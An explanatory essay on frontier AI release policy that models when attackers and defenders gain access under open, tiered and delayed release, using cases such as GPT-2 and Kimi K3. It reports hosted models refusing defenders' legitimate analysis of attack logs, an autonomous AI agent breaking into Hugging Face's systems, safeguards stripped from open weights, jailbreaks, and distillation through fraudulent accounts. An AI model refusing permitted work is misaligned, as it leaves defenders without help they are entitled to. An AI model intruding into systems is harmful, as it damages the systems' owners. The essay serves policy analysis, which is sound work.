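# Open release as the reference point for frontier AI release policy: immediate, tiered and delayed release, and how soon adversaries gain access

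## What are the ways to release a powerful AI model, and who gains access under each?

A release policy is a developer's decision about who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in what form and from what date. For ordinary software this decision is mostly commercial, but for the most capable AI models it also affects public security, because a model that can repair software can also help someone break into it. Some developers let anyone download a new model on the day they announce it. Others run the model on their own computers, sell access to it and refuse certain requests. A few have given a model to chosen security teams before anyone else could try it.

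### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, through an enormous amount of computation, until the model produces good output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as setting how the model prioritizes different parts of its input. The largest version of GPT-2, a text generator that the US company OpenAI announced in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

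A model has open weights when anyone may download, run and modify its parameters. Copying a model is much cheaper than training one, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge or change its behavior by training it further on new examples ("fine-tuning"). Open-weight models often fall short of open source in the traditional sense because their developers keep back the training data or code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

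The alternative is for the developer to keep the file and host the model. Users type into a website, or their programs send requests to the developer's servers, and they receive only the answers. Controlled access means that people can use a model only through such a service, which its developer runs, monitors and can withdraw. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, lists what the operator can do, which is to monitor and throttle use, revoke access, and patch or retire the model.

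Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, used most of these controls within a few weeks of 2026. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, for example one about hacking, an older and less capable model answers instead. The company also stores all traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread across many requests. It then suspended all access to the model. Access was back by 1 July, and Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies of the model would have kept running unchanged.

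The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the loss of these options as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Some weaker measures remain after publication. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests halting downloads, which slows the spread, and quickly releasing a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use. A license can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, citing allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite an explicit ban. Developers can also train a model to resist tampering, but according to AISI, users can undo the current methods in minutes with a few dozen training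 examples.

Hosting has drawbacks for customers, who must send their data to the provider. The provider can raise the price, refuse them service or change the model their product depends on. Open weights avoid these problems and allow research that requires access to the model's internals. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights leaked after 12 days.

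### One skill, two uses

Suppose a program copies incoming messages into a fixed-size block of memory without checking their length. A message that is too long overwrites neighboring memory, and someone who chooses its contents carefully may be able to take control of the machine. A maintainer who finds the bug adds a length check and releases a new version, while an attacker who finds it writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the bug. Both do the same work to find the bug, so a tool that speeds up the search is dual-use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders.

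Mozilla has used successive Claude models in 2026 to make its Firefox browser more secure. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer says the newest model's vulnerability-discovery figures are roughly double its predecessor's. In Anthropic's own test, the same model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. An attacker with access to the model could search Firefox for vulnerabilities in the same way Mozilla does.

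After finding a vulnerability, defenders and attackers have different work left to do. A patch protects nobody until maintainers have tested it and users have installed it, while an attacker still has to pick a target, get in and stay in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes between having a capability and having put it to work. The date on which each side gets the model therefore only partly determines when that side can use it to attack or defend.

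Dual use also makes filtering hard. An attacker and a defender can send the same request to find the weak point in a piece of code, so a filter based only on the request will block some legitimate users. Developers have therefore begun to sort users too, using access tiers that set who may use the model and which safeguards apply to them.

### Four policies

Solaiman describes six levels of release, ranging from systems that only the developer can access, through staged and hosted access, to downloadable weights and finally the publication of everything, including training data. Commey reduces this range to four policies in a mathematical model of the choice.

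Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights in house indefinitely but may give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points) and most biology research tasks. Organizations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A small software firm therefore gets most of the model's capabilities on the first day, but for those most relevant to its own security, it has to win approval, pay for an enterprise plan that includes Anthropic's code-scanning product, or find the same capability elsewhere.

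A defender-first window also begins with private access for a selected group, in this case defenders such as the makers of widely used software, but it has an end date, when the developer publishes the weights for everyone. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a limited group of defenders in April 2026, resembles the start of such a window, but Anthropic followed it with a hosted public model and did not release the weights.

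With safeguarded open weights, the developer releases the model immediately with default protections in place, typically trained refusals and sometimes a bundled content filter, though a skilled user can remove them. AISI considers add-on filters trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, who may never try to disable them. The same defaults also hinder some legitimate work.

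Minimally restricted open weights come with few default protections or none. The security researcher loses no time to refusals, and neither does the criminal.

### Who waits

Three groups matter for the comparison. Sophisticated adversaries are state agencies, criminal groups and other attackers with the means to obtain a capability that a developer withholds. They may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a comparable foreign model, or "distill" the hosted model by training their own on its answers. Any route that gives them an adequate version of the capability is a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and act mainly when access is cheap and easy, so they seldom look for a substitute, and an open release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect systems,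 most of them on small budgets. Examples include a hospital's IT department and a volunteer who maintains code that thousands of companies use.

The table shows what each group gets under each policy. Selected defenders have their own column because a developer can give them early access.

| Policy | Selected defenders | Distributed defenders | Sophisticated adversaries | Opportunistic adversaries |
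|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | The fuller tier, once the developer admits them | The public tier at once; the withheld part only through a substitute | The withheld part as soon as they find a substitute | Little beyond what slips past the safeguards |
| Defender-first window | The model at the start | The weights at the end of the window, or a substitute sooner | A substitute during the window, or the weights at its end | The weights at the end, with default protections |
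| Safeguarded open weights | The weights on day one | The weights on day one, with some refusals | The weights on day one, minus the safeguards they strip out | The weights on day one; the defaults deter some of them |
| Minimally restricted open weights | The weights on day one | The weights on day one | The weights on day one | The weights on day one |

"Day one" slightly overstates access under the open policies, since a download is useless to someone who lacks the hardware to run the model. The row for controlled access has a more serious problem, because attackers and ordinary defenders are both looking for substitutes. Commey's central argument is that the attackers may find theirs sooner. A well-funded agency can steal or distill a model, while a hospital cannot and would not, so restricting access may delay defenders more than attackers.

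In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its responders first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This single case shows that hosted models can turn defenders away, but it gives little indication of how often that happens. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody has measured the refusal rate.

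Dividing attackers into two groups is a simplification. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted malicious users into three levels of skill. The middle level, people with moderate programming ability who could build a tool for web spam, does not fit clearly into either group. These people probably wait as long as the opportunists do, and do more damage once they have access.

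### From GPT-2 to structured access

That sorting of attackers comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-2, the first well-known attempt to use timing as a tool of release policy. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that the larger ones would help people produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the final version, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenAI called the process staged release. Each stage gave it time to study how people used the smaller model before deciding about the next. Meanwhile, four research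 organizations worked with OpenAI on misuse, bias and detection.

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model partly because it judged the model's text to be only slightly more credible than that of the next size down. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of the text, and the largest model got 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums, where the people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding and mostly lost interest by May. However, they acknowledged that state-sponsored groups are much harder to observe.

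Those groups may not have been waiting for the release. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model before the year's final release. A state agency could have done the same in that time. The nine-month delay held back people who could not train such a model and did not want to try, which would include casual spammers and small companies hoping to build a writing aid.

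OpenAI instead hosted its next model, GPT-3, a practice that Shevlane (2022) named structured access. Until then the debate had been about which information to publish and when. Shevlane argued that AI software is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* explains that OpenAI could ban uses of GPT-3 such as targeted political advertising, watch for violations and cut off violators. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A host that discovers serious harm can still narrow the service or close it. The same essay notes that the developer alone decides what to permit, which is a weakness, and suggests handing those decisions to a neutral third party.

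Most frontier developers followed OpenAI, and the meaning of "staged release" changed. In 2019 it meant publishing weights in installments, none of which OpenAI could take back. Today it more often means opening a hosted model to a few users first and to more of them later, or adding functions as the developer gains confidence, and the developer can reverse each of these steps. Developers can also combine hosting with publishing weights. Moonshot, for example, hosted Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

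In either sense, the developer makes some people wait, hoping that attackers will wait longer than defenders or that defenders will use the time better. The GPT-2 record suggests that this hope can easily fail with the most capable attackers. To test it, analysts compare each policy with the open-release benchmark, in which everyone can obtain the weights at the outset, and ask whom each delay or tier holds back and for how long.

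## What is the open-release benchmark, and how close do real releases come to it?

Commey's model begins when a developer already has a powerful dual-use AI model and must choose a release policy. The benchmark is open release, under which every actor, whether a state agency, a criminal group or a hospital, can obtain the model with no wait. Under controlled access, each actor waits a random time T until it obtains an adequate substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates, the average wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for distributed defenders.

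Actors who get the weights at the same moment are still unequal, and Commey's model represents this inequality with three quantities. Usefulness is how much the AI model adds to what an actor can do, which Commey sets at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Reach is how widely defenders take part, and it is 1.00 under open release and 0.18 under controlled access. It matters because extra maintainers cover code and languages that nobody else is looking after. Friction is the share of defensive value lost when default safeguards refuse legitimate work, and Commey sets it at 13%.

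Under safeguarded open release, defenders get 0.95 from the model plus 0.55 from full participation, or 1.50 in total, and friction cuts this to about 1.31. Adversaries strip out the safeguards and keep their full 1.10. All of these numbers are assumptions. If participation added only 0.20, the defenders' total would be about 1.00, less than the adversaries' 1.10, even though both sides would still get the weights on the same day.

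### A hypothetical release and the models already online

The open-release benchmark is usually hypothetical. For a model that its developer is withholding, it means imagining what would happen if the developer published it today. People who argue about release also use a second yardstick, the open models that anyone can already download, such as GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. These models are among the substitutes for a withheld model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A short lag like that makes the hypothetical release less consequential, because more of the capability is already available. Judging a release by what it adds to existing tools is the idea behind marginal risk.

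AI researchers mostly use "benchmark" to mean a capability test. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists dozens of them. On one coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scored 88.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0. Such scores are evidence of how good a substitute K3 might be for coding work, but they don't measure who can run K3 or when they could start, which is what the open-release benchmark is about. Commey also ties adequacy to a particular capability, so a model might replace the withheld one for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

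### What "delay" is measured from

A reference case settles where the counting starts. Take a defender-first window of six months. The table gives the average waits that follow from Commey's illustrative rates, for defenders whom the developer did not select and for sophisticated adversaries. Each group gets the capability when it finds a substitute or when the window ends, whichever comes first. (Commey's own calculation leaves out substitutes that unselected defenders find during the window. The table counts them.)

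| Policy | Unselected defenders | Sophisticated adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 months | 0 months |
| Six-month window, then release | 5.1 months | 4.8 months |
| Controlled access | 17.1 months | 12.6 months |

Compared with open release, the window delays access by about five months for these defenders and nearly five months for adversaries. Compared with controlled access, it gives these defenders the capability a year earlier and adversaries almost eight months earlier. So someone who favors openness and someone who favors control can both describe the same policy accurately and still disagree about whether it is a delay.

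The choice of reference doesn't change which policy scores best, because it subtracts the same number from every policy's score. Commey plots welfare relative to controlled access but measures access times from open release. Reporting only one comparison can mislead. If a developer would otherwise never publish the weights, calling its window "a six-month delay" compares it with an open release that would not have happened.

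Open release is also closer to the defender-first window than the four-way list of policies suggests. In simplified form, Commey scores a window of length τ as

W(τ) = w(τ) − Kτ + e^(−ρτ) × W(safeguarded open release)

Here w(τ) collects the benefits, harms and risks that build up during the window, K is the yearly loss from making everyone else wait, and the last term is the value of releasing the safeguarded weights afterwards, discounted at the rate ρ because it arrives later. When τ is zero, w(τ) and the waiting loss are both zero and the discount factor is one, which leaves exactly the score of safeguarded open release. A developer deciding between a defender-first window and safeguarded open release is therefore choosing how many days the window should last. Because a window of length zero is the same policy as safeguarded open release, Commey counts them once when tallying results.

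### From download to effective use

So far the benchmark assumes that an actor who can download the model can use it. Commey relaxes this by giving each actor i a lag ℓᵢ between the release of the weights and effective use. Under open release, the actor then has effective use at the earlier of two times:

effective use = min(Tᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Suppose a hospital needs nine months to find the money, hardware and staff to run a new model. Its effective use begins in month four if a vendor starts selling it a comparable tool then, and in month nine if no substitute appears. Setting every ℓᵢ to zero gives the original benchmark.

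The lag affects an actor much as a window does. At Commey's rate for defenders, a nine-month lag means they wait about seven months on average for a model that is officially available to everyone on day one. If sophisticated adversaries have no lag, they have the capability for those seven months while defenders don't.

Commey varied both lags, the times defenders and sophisticated adversaries take to put the weights to work, from zero to 0.75 years and kept the other inputs at their baseline values. Both groups receive the weights on the same date throughout. Immediate safeguarded release does better than the defender-first window only when defenders have the shorter lag. At the baseline, where both lags are zero, the defender-first window does better.

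If defenders need one month to be ready, adversaries need nine, and nobody finds a substitute in the meantime, publishing today gives all defenders an eight-month head start, while an early-access window would help only the selected ones. If defenders instead need nine months and adversaries need one, publishing lets adversaries act eight months before defenders are ready, so it makes sense to let a selected group of defenders deploy its protection first.

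The grid tests the logic on a single set of invented inputs. Each group has one fixed lag, so the grid leaves out queues for scarce hardware and differences between, say, a bank and a school. The lag delays only the capabilities of defenders and sophisticated adversaries. Opportunistic misuse and the wider benefits of openness still begin on release day, which overstates both when the model is too big for most people to run.

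Nobody has measured the two lags. Attackers may well be quicker when they can work from a published fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

### Announcement day and weights day

An earlier gap can occur between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. Commey collected dates from developers' announcements for five releases. The weights for GPT-2's largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, and Kimi K3's came out 11 days after. Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024), DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) all came with their weights on the day of the announcement. Commey picked the five to illustrate different paths, so they cannot show what is typical.

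The analyst firm RedMonk reports in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026) that the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights seems to be growing, with Chinese developers typically taking 10 to 14 days and US developers often taking a hundred or more, if they publish the weights at all. RedMonk's clearest example is Meta, which in early August 2026 announced a small open model, Muse Glimmer, with weights "coming soon", and then announced a newer version, also with weights to follow, before the first model's weights had appeared.

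RedMonk lists Llama 3.1 at 96 days, where Commey lists zero, and does not explain what it counts from. It may be counting from 18 April 2024, 96 days before Llama 3.1 came out, when Meta launched the smaller Llama 3 models and mentioned that a much larger one was still in training. If so, both figures are right, because RedMonk counts from the first mention of the model and Commey from its launch. RedMonk's range for US developers is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss, and RedMonk does not list the models behind that range. The claim that the gap is lengthening is plausible for Meta but has little support for other developers.

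Kimi K3 has the best-documented release dates, though accounts of its launch differ by a day. The AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis dates the launch to 16 July 2026, based on Moonshot's blog index and its post on X. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July, which may only reflect a time-zone difference. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), offered hosted access on launch day and promised the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves during the eleven days in between. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirms that Moonshot met its deadline but calls the license modified MIT, a label that Moonshot used for the previous Kimi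 generation and dropped for K3.

RedMonk thinks that delays like K3's eleven-day wait, once mostly a matter of safety review, are now more likely to be commercial. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software companies use to run large models, gives a more practical explanation for K3. Its team says that it proposed the delay and that Moonshot agreed. K3 has an unusual design that existing software could not run properly. Developers of that software needed a finished model and a fixed date to work toward, while Moonshot was busy with its own product launch.

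The two explanations are compatible, since Moonshot also had eleven days as the main seller of K3. It could not make full use of them because it ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch.

If vLLM's account is right, delaying the weights allowed time to prepare the software for running them, which was ready when they came out on 27 July. Had Moonshot published the weights on 16 July, when it announced the model, this would have counted as a same-day release, but most people who downloaded them would have had no good way to run them. The number of days between announcement and weights is therefore a poor measure of how far a release falls short of the benchmark.

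Moonshot and the vLLM team approved a few trusted partners to test K3 before its public release. Baseten, which sells access to models it hosts, received the weights early so that it could open its service on release day, according to its *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. The companies with early access were preparing to sell the model and were not chosen for their role in defense.

### Downloadable, but not usable by everyone

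The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder than downloading it. K3 activates only a small fraction of its weights for each piece of text, but the computer has to keep all of them in fast memory on its AI accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the calculations. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of deployment instructions, lists 1,128 gigabytes of this memory for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so K3 needs two such servers.

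Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast connections between them to serve Kimi K3 efficiently to many users. Commey cites that figure to show how much "downloadable" and "usable" can differ, but the minimum is much lower. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), eight of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, or eight of a comparable AMD chip, while the older B200 generation needs at least 16. Even the minimum is far beyond the reach of a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital, though a state agency could easily obtain it.

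Renting chips narrows the gap. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, had K3 running on 32 older H100 chips the day after the weights came out, for $64 an hour. A ten-hour investigation would cost $640, which many organizations could afford in an emergency. Running the model around the clock for a year would cost about $560,000. Renters also need someone who can spread a model over 32 chips, and small defenders rarely have one on staff.

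Most people will use K3 on someone else's servers. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison counted seven companies offering it on release day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most of them matched Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Hosting closes the gap almost completely for a volunteer whose code is already public, since the volunteer has nothing to hide from the host and needs no hardware. It helps less when the material is sensitive. A hospital, for example, may be unable to send patient records or network details to an outside company. The responders at Hugging Face moved to their own machines because hosted models had refused the work, but the move also kept evidence of the July break-in from outside providers.

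Hosting also removes the hardware barrier for opportunistic adversaries, who, like the volunteer, are short of GPUs. They still face each host's controls, but with seven hosts they have seven chances to find a lax one. Sophisticated adversaries gain the least from hosting because they can buy or rent their own machines and keep their requests private.

People who use an open model through a hosting company have a kind of controlled access, with several competing companies acting as gatekeepers. Moonshot AI keeps some influence over which companies host its models. Its license requires any company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. The newsletter Interconnected argues that almost every cloud company exceeds that threshold. If Moonshot refused to sign, it would stop firms that respect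 licenses but not criminals.

Law can produce the same imbalance. Within a week of the K3 release, US officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to RedMonk. Such a ban would delay law-abiding US defenders by further months or indefinitely, while an attacker who had already downloaded the model could ignore it.

### Four dates to record

A single release date is therefore a poor guide to when anyone could use a model. Commey proposes that release records track the announcement, hosted access, the release of the weights, and deployment by particular actors as separate milestones. The record for Kimi K3 is shown below.

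| Milestone | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Announcement | 16 July 2026 |
| Hosted access | 16 July, from Moonshot; new subscriptions stopped three days later |
| Weights | 27 July for the public; earlier for approved partners |
| Deployment by particular actors | Baseten on release day; Hyperstack on 28 July; no dates for hospitals, volunteer maintainers or attackers |

An afternoon's reading of public announcements was enough to fill in the first three rows. The last row, where the lags that decide the comparison in Commey's grid belong, is mostly blank. Companies that sell computing have good reason to publish the hour at which they got K3 working, but hospitals have little reason to and attackers have none. Commey also suggests updating the record whenever a new substitute appears or running costs fall, because either can bring forward the date when an actor that could not run the original gets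 an adequate version.

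## How much longer does each side wait when a model is withheld?

In 2019, critics of OpenAI's staged release argued that a determined attacker could train a copy of GPT-2 anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat that argument as part of a larger question. They ask whether an attacker would obtain the knowledge even if nobody published it, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether the attacker could understand a publication well enough to use it. Both questions also apply to defenders, along with whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

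Publication therefore matters most to attackers of moderate ability, who can apply a result but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone, and who falls within it depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight helps experts who were already close to finding it, while trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because many AI attacks exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to fix than software. That worry applies less to a model that finds software bugs. They also noted that the defenders are sometimes companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably make the relevant discovery before an attacker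 did. Commey has hospitals and volunteer maintainers in mind, and unsurprisingly worries more about defenders waiting longer.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk somewhere less visible, as users turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls in 2024 and 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

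These examples show that people get round restrictions, but not how long it took them or how many others gave up. A control that delays smuggled chips and raises their price has partly worked. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. Whether it does depends largely on how long it takes to get round the limits, which Commey models.

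### A wait at a constant rate

Under controlled access, Commey gives each group a substitution rate, λ, and assumes that it stays constant. In any short stretch of time, a group that is still waiting has the same chance of finding a substitute, roughly λ multiplied by the length of the stretch. A group that has searched for a year is no closer than one that started this morning. The chance that a group is still waiting after t years is then

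P(still waiting) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for distributed defenders. A rate of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of success within a year. That chance is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61%, and for defenders it is about 50%. The adversaries' lead is also only a tendency. If the two waits are independent, defenders find a substitute first in 0.70/(0.95 + 0.70) of cases, or 42%.

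Each rate combines several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation or a rival's open release. An actor is still waiting only if every route has failed so far, so the chances multiply:

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)

Several routes therefore behave like a single route whose rate is the sum of their rates. Commey gives only the totals, so the table splits them among routes using invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

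| Route to a substitute | Sophisticated adversaries | Distributed defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's open release | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distillation | 0.30 | 0 |
| Theft or leakage | 0.05 | 0 |
| Resold access | 0.05 | 0 |
| Independent development | 0.05 | 0 |
| Approved access to a rival's hosted model | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The first row favors defenders, since a hospital probably needs longer than a state agency to start using a rival's weights. Adversaries can use that route and several others that law-abiding defenders avoid. To gain access sooner than adversaries, defenders need legitimate routes that are closed to attackers, such as a rival's access program that admits hospitals and rejects criminals. Commey also explains how incentives can create the gap. Each actor searches harder until having the capability sooner no longer justifies the extra effort, so an actor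 with more to gain or better means of circumvention has a higher rate.

There is evidence that people use some of these routes. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar accusations against six companies and traces part of the training of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused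 of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If the accusation is right, an attacker doesn't need to distill anything and can wait to download the result, because Moonshot publishes its weights.

A withheld model can leak much sooner. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had been continuously using Claude Mythos Preview since its release. Anthropic had reserved the model for selected defenders. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

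### Time spent with the capability

Commey first compares the groups by how long each has the capability, giving later time less weight. The illustrative calculation uses a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so a day of access one year from now counts for about 70% as much as a day today, and a day two years from now about half as much. A group that has the capability from the start and keeps it forever scores 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years.

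A group that finds its substitute at time T scores e^(−ρT)/ρ. Because T is random, Commey takes the average, and for a constant-rate wait the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The expected score under controlled access is therefore

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

For sophisticated adversaries this is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years. For defenders it is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Open release would give both groups 2.86, so adversaries lose 0.77 and defenders lose 0.95 when the model is withheld.

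The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with the substitution rate λ at any positive discount rate ρ. This gives Commey's first proposition, that under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries spend more discounted time with the capability than defenders do if and only if their substitution rate is higher. The discount rate affects only the size of the advantage, which is 0.18 discounted years at ρ = 0.35 and approaches the difference between the two average waits, about four and a half months, as ρ approaches zero.

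### What release adds by a given date

A policymaker often cares about a particular date, such as the end of a year in which hospitals are replacing old systems. Let q be the usefulness of the capability to a group. Under controlled access the group has found a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Open release raises that probability to one, so the expected capability it adds is

gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

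This is Commey's second proposition. At one year, with q set to 1 for both groups, release adds about 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic adversaries rarely look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release adds almost all of q at any date.

The next table repeats the calculation for three dates. The last two columns use Commey's own usefulness values, without the extra value for wide participation by defenders.

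| Date after release | Adversaries, equal usefulness | Defenders, equal usefulness | Adversaries, q = 1.10 | Defenders, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With Commey's own values, adversaries gain more from release than defenders do for about the first seven months, because the capability is worth more to them and few people on either side have found a substitute yet. After that, defenders gain more, because so many adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Someone who argues that release mainly helps defenders should therefore say what date they mean.

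In general, release adds more to defenders when

q_D / q_S > e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t)

where S stands for sophisticated adversaries and D for defenders. Only the difference between the two rates appears in this condition, so a route that serves both groups equally cancels out. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss one such route. They think researchers should ignore the chance that a rival will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every laboratory could excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

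Commey counts rivals' releases. Removing them from the invented split above lowers the rates to 0.45 for adversaries and 0.20 for defenders, and raises the one-year gains from release to 0.64 and 0.82. Defenders still gain more, but the release decision matters much more to both groups. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes sense for a norm that laboratories could adopt together. It is less convincing when the rival is a foreign company that would publish regardless, because a developer that ignores such a company will overestimate how long withholding its own model keeps a capability from attackers.

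### Two cases in which adversaries gain more

Commey constructs two counterexamples, both measured at one year. In the first, the capability is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), but defenders find substitutes faster, waiting eight months on average (λ_D = 1.5) compared with five years for adversaries (λ_S = 0.2). Release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries (0.819) as to defenders (0.223). This is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's case of the large platform with its own researchers. A bank with an AI department facing a fraud ring might also fit.

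In the second, adversaries are four times as fast, with λ_S = 2 and λ_D = 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to them. Release adds 5e^(−2), or 0.677, to adversaries and e^(−0.5), or 0.607, to defenders. Withholding still leaves adversaries with more discounted time than defenders, as the first proposition requires, but release would help adversaries more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give uranium enrichment as an example of a very lopsided capability, since the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Commey's result depends on timing, because the two gains become equal at about thirteen months, and after that release adds more to defenders.

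Even when the inequality favors defenders, releasing the model may not be the better policy, because both propositions cover only who has the capability. A government or developer also has to consider what each group would do with it. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it. With one-year gains of 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, the margin in favor of release is 0.11. Opportunistic adversaries gain nearly 1, so release makes security worse if a unit of capability does more than about 11% as much harm in their hands. This calculation leaves out the irreversibility of publishing weights and the wider benefits of openness.

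Withholding a model from a hostile state that already has an equivalent one achieves nothing, but thousands of less capable people may still be waiting for access.

### Testing the assumptions

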